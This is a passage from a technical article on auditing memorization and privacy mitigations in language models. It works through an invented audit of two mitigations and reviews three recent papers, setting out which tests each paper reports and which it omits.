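A still helped, since the original model leaked 31% of the letters in the same test. Within 1,000 samples, A's model leaked 58 of the 120 letters that the original model had completed exactly, so for about half of these letters, A only hid the text from the developers' test.

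The pattern suggests how the mitigation hides memorization. Near copies under greedy decoding mean the model changes a few tokens and then returns to the letter's original wording. The leaks in repeated samples mean the true text is still far more probable than it would be if the model hadn't trained on it. Fine-tuning on other letters can't teach the model the wording of these letters, so the extra leaks after fine-tuning probably come from memorized text.

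These results would fit a mitigation that trained against a similarity score, or one that used gradient ascent too lightly. To narrow down the cause, the testers use the replicas to compare token probabilities for the letters memorized before treatment. In the replica treated with A, the first two tokens of the true suffix have an average probability of 0.05, compared with 0.2 in the retrained replica. The later tokens average 0.9, compared with 0.4. A has therefore made the start of each memorized passage unusually improbable and left the rest almost intact.

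If this explanation is right, a prompt containing those two tokens will make the model reproduce the letters again. When the testers try such a prompt on the full model, A's model completes 10% of the letters exactly, nearly as many as the original.

Other patterns would point to other causes:

| Result | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Only near copies exceed the control rate | An output filter, or training against exact copies | Switch off the filter, or search for the protected details |
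| Leaks appear only after fine-tuning | The model still holds the text but avoids it | Fine-tune the retrained replica in the same way |
| Only canary detection exceeds the control rate | Traces too weak to extract, or over-unlearning | See whether the canaries score above or below unseen ones |
| Leaks fall for controls as well, and accuracy drops | A damaged model | Test ordinary tasks |

### Mitigation B

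B passes on both claims. Its worst result on the letters is three leaks in 1,000 after fine-tuning, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9%. It leaves four of the 400 canaries detectable, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.5%. Both are within the limits set at the start. The replica treated with B also differs no more from the retrained replica than two retraining runs differ from each other.

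B probably changed what the model learned from the letters, for example by masking the details before training. An output filter couldn't have produced these results, because the testers ran the fine-tuning and canary tests directly on the weights.

Those tests matter because a mitigation can reach the control level on one measure without removing any memorization. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) audited four mitigations for an image generator. Before treatment, the outputs for memorized images had a median similarity of 0.329 to the originals. Every mitigation brought this to within 0.01 of the level expected without memorization. But all four act during generation and leave the model's weights unchanged.

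Passing a membership inference test would not have been enough by itself either. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that a record can escape membership inference without being forgotten, because the model's internal features for unlearned records still differ from those for records it was never trained on. B's verdict rests on several tests that would fail for different reasons.

### Freezing the mitigation and separating the roles

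The developers must not change the mitigation once the held-out tests begin. Suppose a team tries 20 versions that each leak 1% of letters, and tests each on 300 letters. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no leaks, but if the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 shows none, and the team would naturally choose that one.

Testers must also fix their whole procedure before seeing any scores, including the prompts, the decoding rule, the scoring method and the target false-positive rate. The conformal test's false-positive guarantee, as Cooper and colleagues state it, requires this. Only the threshold is set later, because the tester calculates it from the control scores.

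Testers also have to choose their attacks before seeing the results. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that using a different membership attack could change which unlearning method ranked best, so someone who chose the attack afterwards could choose which method won. In the invented audit, the testers name several attacks in advance and report the strongest result. They select the result for the controls in the same way.

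The testers did not tune the mitigation, and they keep the control letters, the list of canaries and the held-out measures secret until the verdict. Testing an improved version of A would require new canaries and a new held-out measure.

### Allowing for several tests

The more tests an audit includes, the more likely a good mitigation is to fail one by chance. With five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfect mitigation would fail at least one 23% of the time. Requiring significance at the 1% level on each test reduces this to about 5%. The rule for passing needs no such correction, because a mitigation has to pass every test, so extra tests can only make passing harder.

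Claims about individual letters need more caution than claims about the group, because the conformal test's false-positive rate applies to each letter separately. To name the letters A had failed to protect, with at most a 5% chance of naming any letter wrongly, the testers would need a p-value of 0.005% or lower for each letter they name, using a simple correction for testing 1,000 letters. The smallest possible p-value with 1,000 controls is about 0.1%, so they would need roughly 20,000 controls. With the controls they have, they can report group rates and read the highest-scoring letters by hand.

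### Reporting intervals

A result of zero still needs a confidence interval, because finding no leaks in 1,000 independent trials is compatible with a leak rate as high as about 0.3%. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, fails here because every resample of a list of zeros is also all zeros.

The trials must also be independent. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *GSS*, made eight attempts to extract each of 145 passages and obtained no exact copies. They treated this as 145 trials, which gives an upper limit of 2.5%. Counting all 1,160 attempts would have given 0.3%, but if one attempt on a passage fails, the next is likely to fail too. Likewise, 1,000 samples from each of 1,000 letters count as 1,000 trials, not a million. If several letters concern the same patient, the testers should count each patient as one trial.

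In the published report, the testers should give the numbers of leaks and trials behind every percentage, including those from tests that went badly. They should also explain how they chose the controls and whether they checked them for training text. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the 0.2% in the control column is a fair baseline.

### Checking that the model still works

A destroyed model can do well on a privacy test, as happened with gradient ascent in MUSE, so the audit also has to check whether the model is still useful. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) reports the same problem with gradient ascent in a record-by-record privacy audit.

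Zhang and colleagues report a similar case in a small language model with planted text. Their version of NPO cut exact reproduction from 100% to 0% but raised perplexity from 58 to 858. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

In the invented audit, both mitigations lowered the score on the general benchmark by less than one percentage point. The testers should also try the tasks the company built the model for, such as drafting an appointment letter, because a mitigation aimed at letters is most likely to reduce performance on those tasks.

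### Gated steering

Three recent papers show how published evaluations compare with this checklist. Zhang and colleagues' paper appeared in February 2026, and they later revised it under the title *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*. Their method, gated subspace steering, intervenes while the model is running and doesn't change the weights:

1. The researchers compare the model with a reference model that has seen less of the text, and mark the tokens for which the main model is unusually confident.
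2. From these tokens they calculate a direction in the model's internal activations that signals memorization, and another along which to correct it.
3. During generation, the method applies the correction only when the signal exceeds a threshold.

In the main result, the share of test passages that Pythia 6.9B reproduced exactly under greedy decoding fell from 89.3% to 7.0%. Perplexity rose from 19.5 to 29.2, so the model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

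The revised paper adds tests that many evaluations leave out, and they show that the exact-match result overstates the protection. On Pythia 2.8B, exact copies fell from 46.1% of passages to 8.9%, but looser copies, with a similarity of at least 0.5, fell only from 42.2% to 34.1%. Exact copying dropped by about four-fifths, while exact and looser copying together dropped by about half. In another experiment, the share of outputs that resembled the original in meaning without copying it exactly rose from 31% to 36% under weak steering.

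The researchers also tested personal data by adding 100 fictional customer records to the fine-tuning data of Qwen2.5 7B. Each record contained an email address, a phone number and an account number. The table shows how many complete records the model output, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems, which made up the rest of the fine-tuning data.

| Copies of each record | Steering | Complete records extracted | Mathematics accuracy |
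|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 77 | 61% |
| 3 | Moderate | 59 | 55% |
| 3 | Strong | 1 | 22% |
| 8 | None | 100 | 60% |
| 8 | Moderate | 100 | 59% |
| 8 | Strong | 84 | 47% |

With three copies of each record, strong steering hid almost every record but removed most of the model's ability at mathematics. Rewording the request made little difference to these results. With eight copies, the steered model still output all 100 email addresses.

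The eight-attempt test is less informative about exact copying because the untreated model produced no exact copies either. However, the share of passages with at least half of their tokens matched fell from 54% to zero. For another set of attacks, the researchers say they list only the settings in which steering helped, so those results can't show how often it didn't.

They report no membership test on the steered model and no attack designed around the threshold. They also state that the method doesn't remove information from the weights, so it could support the service claim but not the weights claim, since anyone with the weights can run the model without the steering.

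### The information bottleneck

*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (November 2026) describes a method that adds a trained layer just before the output of a frozen model. The layer compresses the model's internal representation and adds noise to it during training, which is meant to preserve general knowledge but discard exact wording.

For the main test, the researchers took overlapping 100-token passages from books and counted those whose ending the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 0.1%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

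| Book | Original model | With an ordinary added layer | With the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 1,485 | 974 | 351 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 |

The reduction ranges from 97% for *The Fellowship of the Ring* to 33% for *Crime and Punishment*, so an average over the books would hide a large difference in protection.

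The evaluation has two strengths. It measures generation probability instead of relying on greedy decoding, and its extraction score seems to have played no part in the layer's design. The researchers trained the layer on reasoning problems, not on the books, and took the settings from earlier work. This makes the extraction score closer to a held-out metric than the scores in most papers on mitigations.

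The most useful addition would be a control book published after the model's training. A passage's probability is a product over many tokens, so a small drop in confidence on all text can look like forgetting. If the new layer lowered the probability of every token in any text by 14%, the probability of a 20-token ending would fall about twentyfold (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The ordinary added layer controls for part of this effect, but the bottleneck may reduce confidence more than an ordinary layer does, and a control book would show by how much.

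The effect on usefulness depended on the model. Qwen3 8B stayed within two percentage points of its original score on all six benchmarks. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 64.0% to 59.8%, but it also fell to 60.0% with the ordinary layer. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 15.5% to 25.2% with either layer.

The paper doesn't report tests for near copies, personal data or membership. Because the method leaves the original weights unchanged, it also addresses only the service claim.

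### Randomized masked fine-tuning

The third method changes the training data. In *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, Joshi and Smith (2025) keep the first occurrence of each email address and replace every later one with a lookalike. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 10,000 Enron emails, in which one address occurred 879 times.

To measure leakage, they gave the model 16,000 openings of web pages, generated one greedy continuation of each, and counted the distinct Enron addresses that appeared in full. Averaged over 30 versions saved during fine-tuning, masking reduced the extraction rate by 80.8%, and perplexity on unseen Enron emails rose by 5.7%. Removing the email headers that contained repeated addresses reduced extraction less, by 69.4%, and raised perplexity more, by 23.9%. Masking had similar results on a second model, GPT-Neo 1.3B.

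The absolute numbers are small. On average, the extraction rate fell from 0.308% to 0.049% of the addresses. If these are percentages of the 24,480 different addresses in the training emails, the number extracted fell from about 75 to about 12.

Web-page openings have little to do with Enron, so the test measures propensity more than capability. It shows that addresses come up less often in unrelated use. Joshi and Smith don't report tests using prompts taken from the emails, repeated sampling, partial addresses or membership inference. They also give no count for a model without the Enron fine-tuning. That count would be especially useful for GPT-Neo, because its original training data, the Pile, already contained Enron emails.

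The method may also be open to an adaptive attack. Each lookalike keeps one randomly chosen part of the real address: the first name, the last name or the domain. In the paper's example, kay.mann@enron.com could become bob.mann@yahoo.org. An address that occurs 879 times leaves 878 lookalikes, and about a third of them keep the real last name. A tester could prompt the model with the text around the address, draw many samples, and combine the most common first name, last name and domain. Nobody has reported trying this, so the flaw is only a possibility, but it is worth testing.

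### Which tests the three papers report

A dash in the table means that the paper reports no such test. It doesn't mean that the mitigation would fail it.

| Test | Gated steering | Information bottleneck | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near copies or similar meaning | Yes | – | – |
| Repeated sampling or generation probability | Eight attempts per passage | Generation probability | – |
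| Changed prompts | Reworded requests, several lengths | Several lengths | Web-page openings only |
| Leak rate on matched unseen text | – | – | – |
| Comparison with a model that never saw the text | Only to check the memorization signal | – | – |
| Fine-tuning to recover the text | – | – | – |
| Membership inference on the treated model | – | – | – |
| Usefulness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Which missing tests matter most differs among the three mitigations. Gated steering and the information bottleneck leave the original weights in place, so they can be undone without fine-tuning. For these two, the test on matched unseen text would add the most. Masked fine-tuning changes what the model learns, so it could in principle support a claim about the weights. The next tests for that claim are the fine-tuning and membership tests, with a model fine-tuned without the protected addresses as the comparison.
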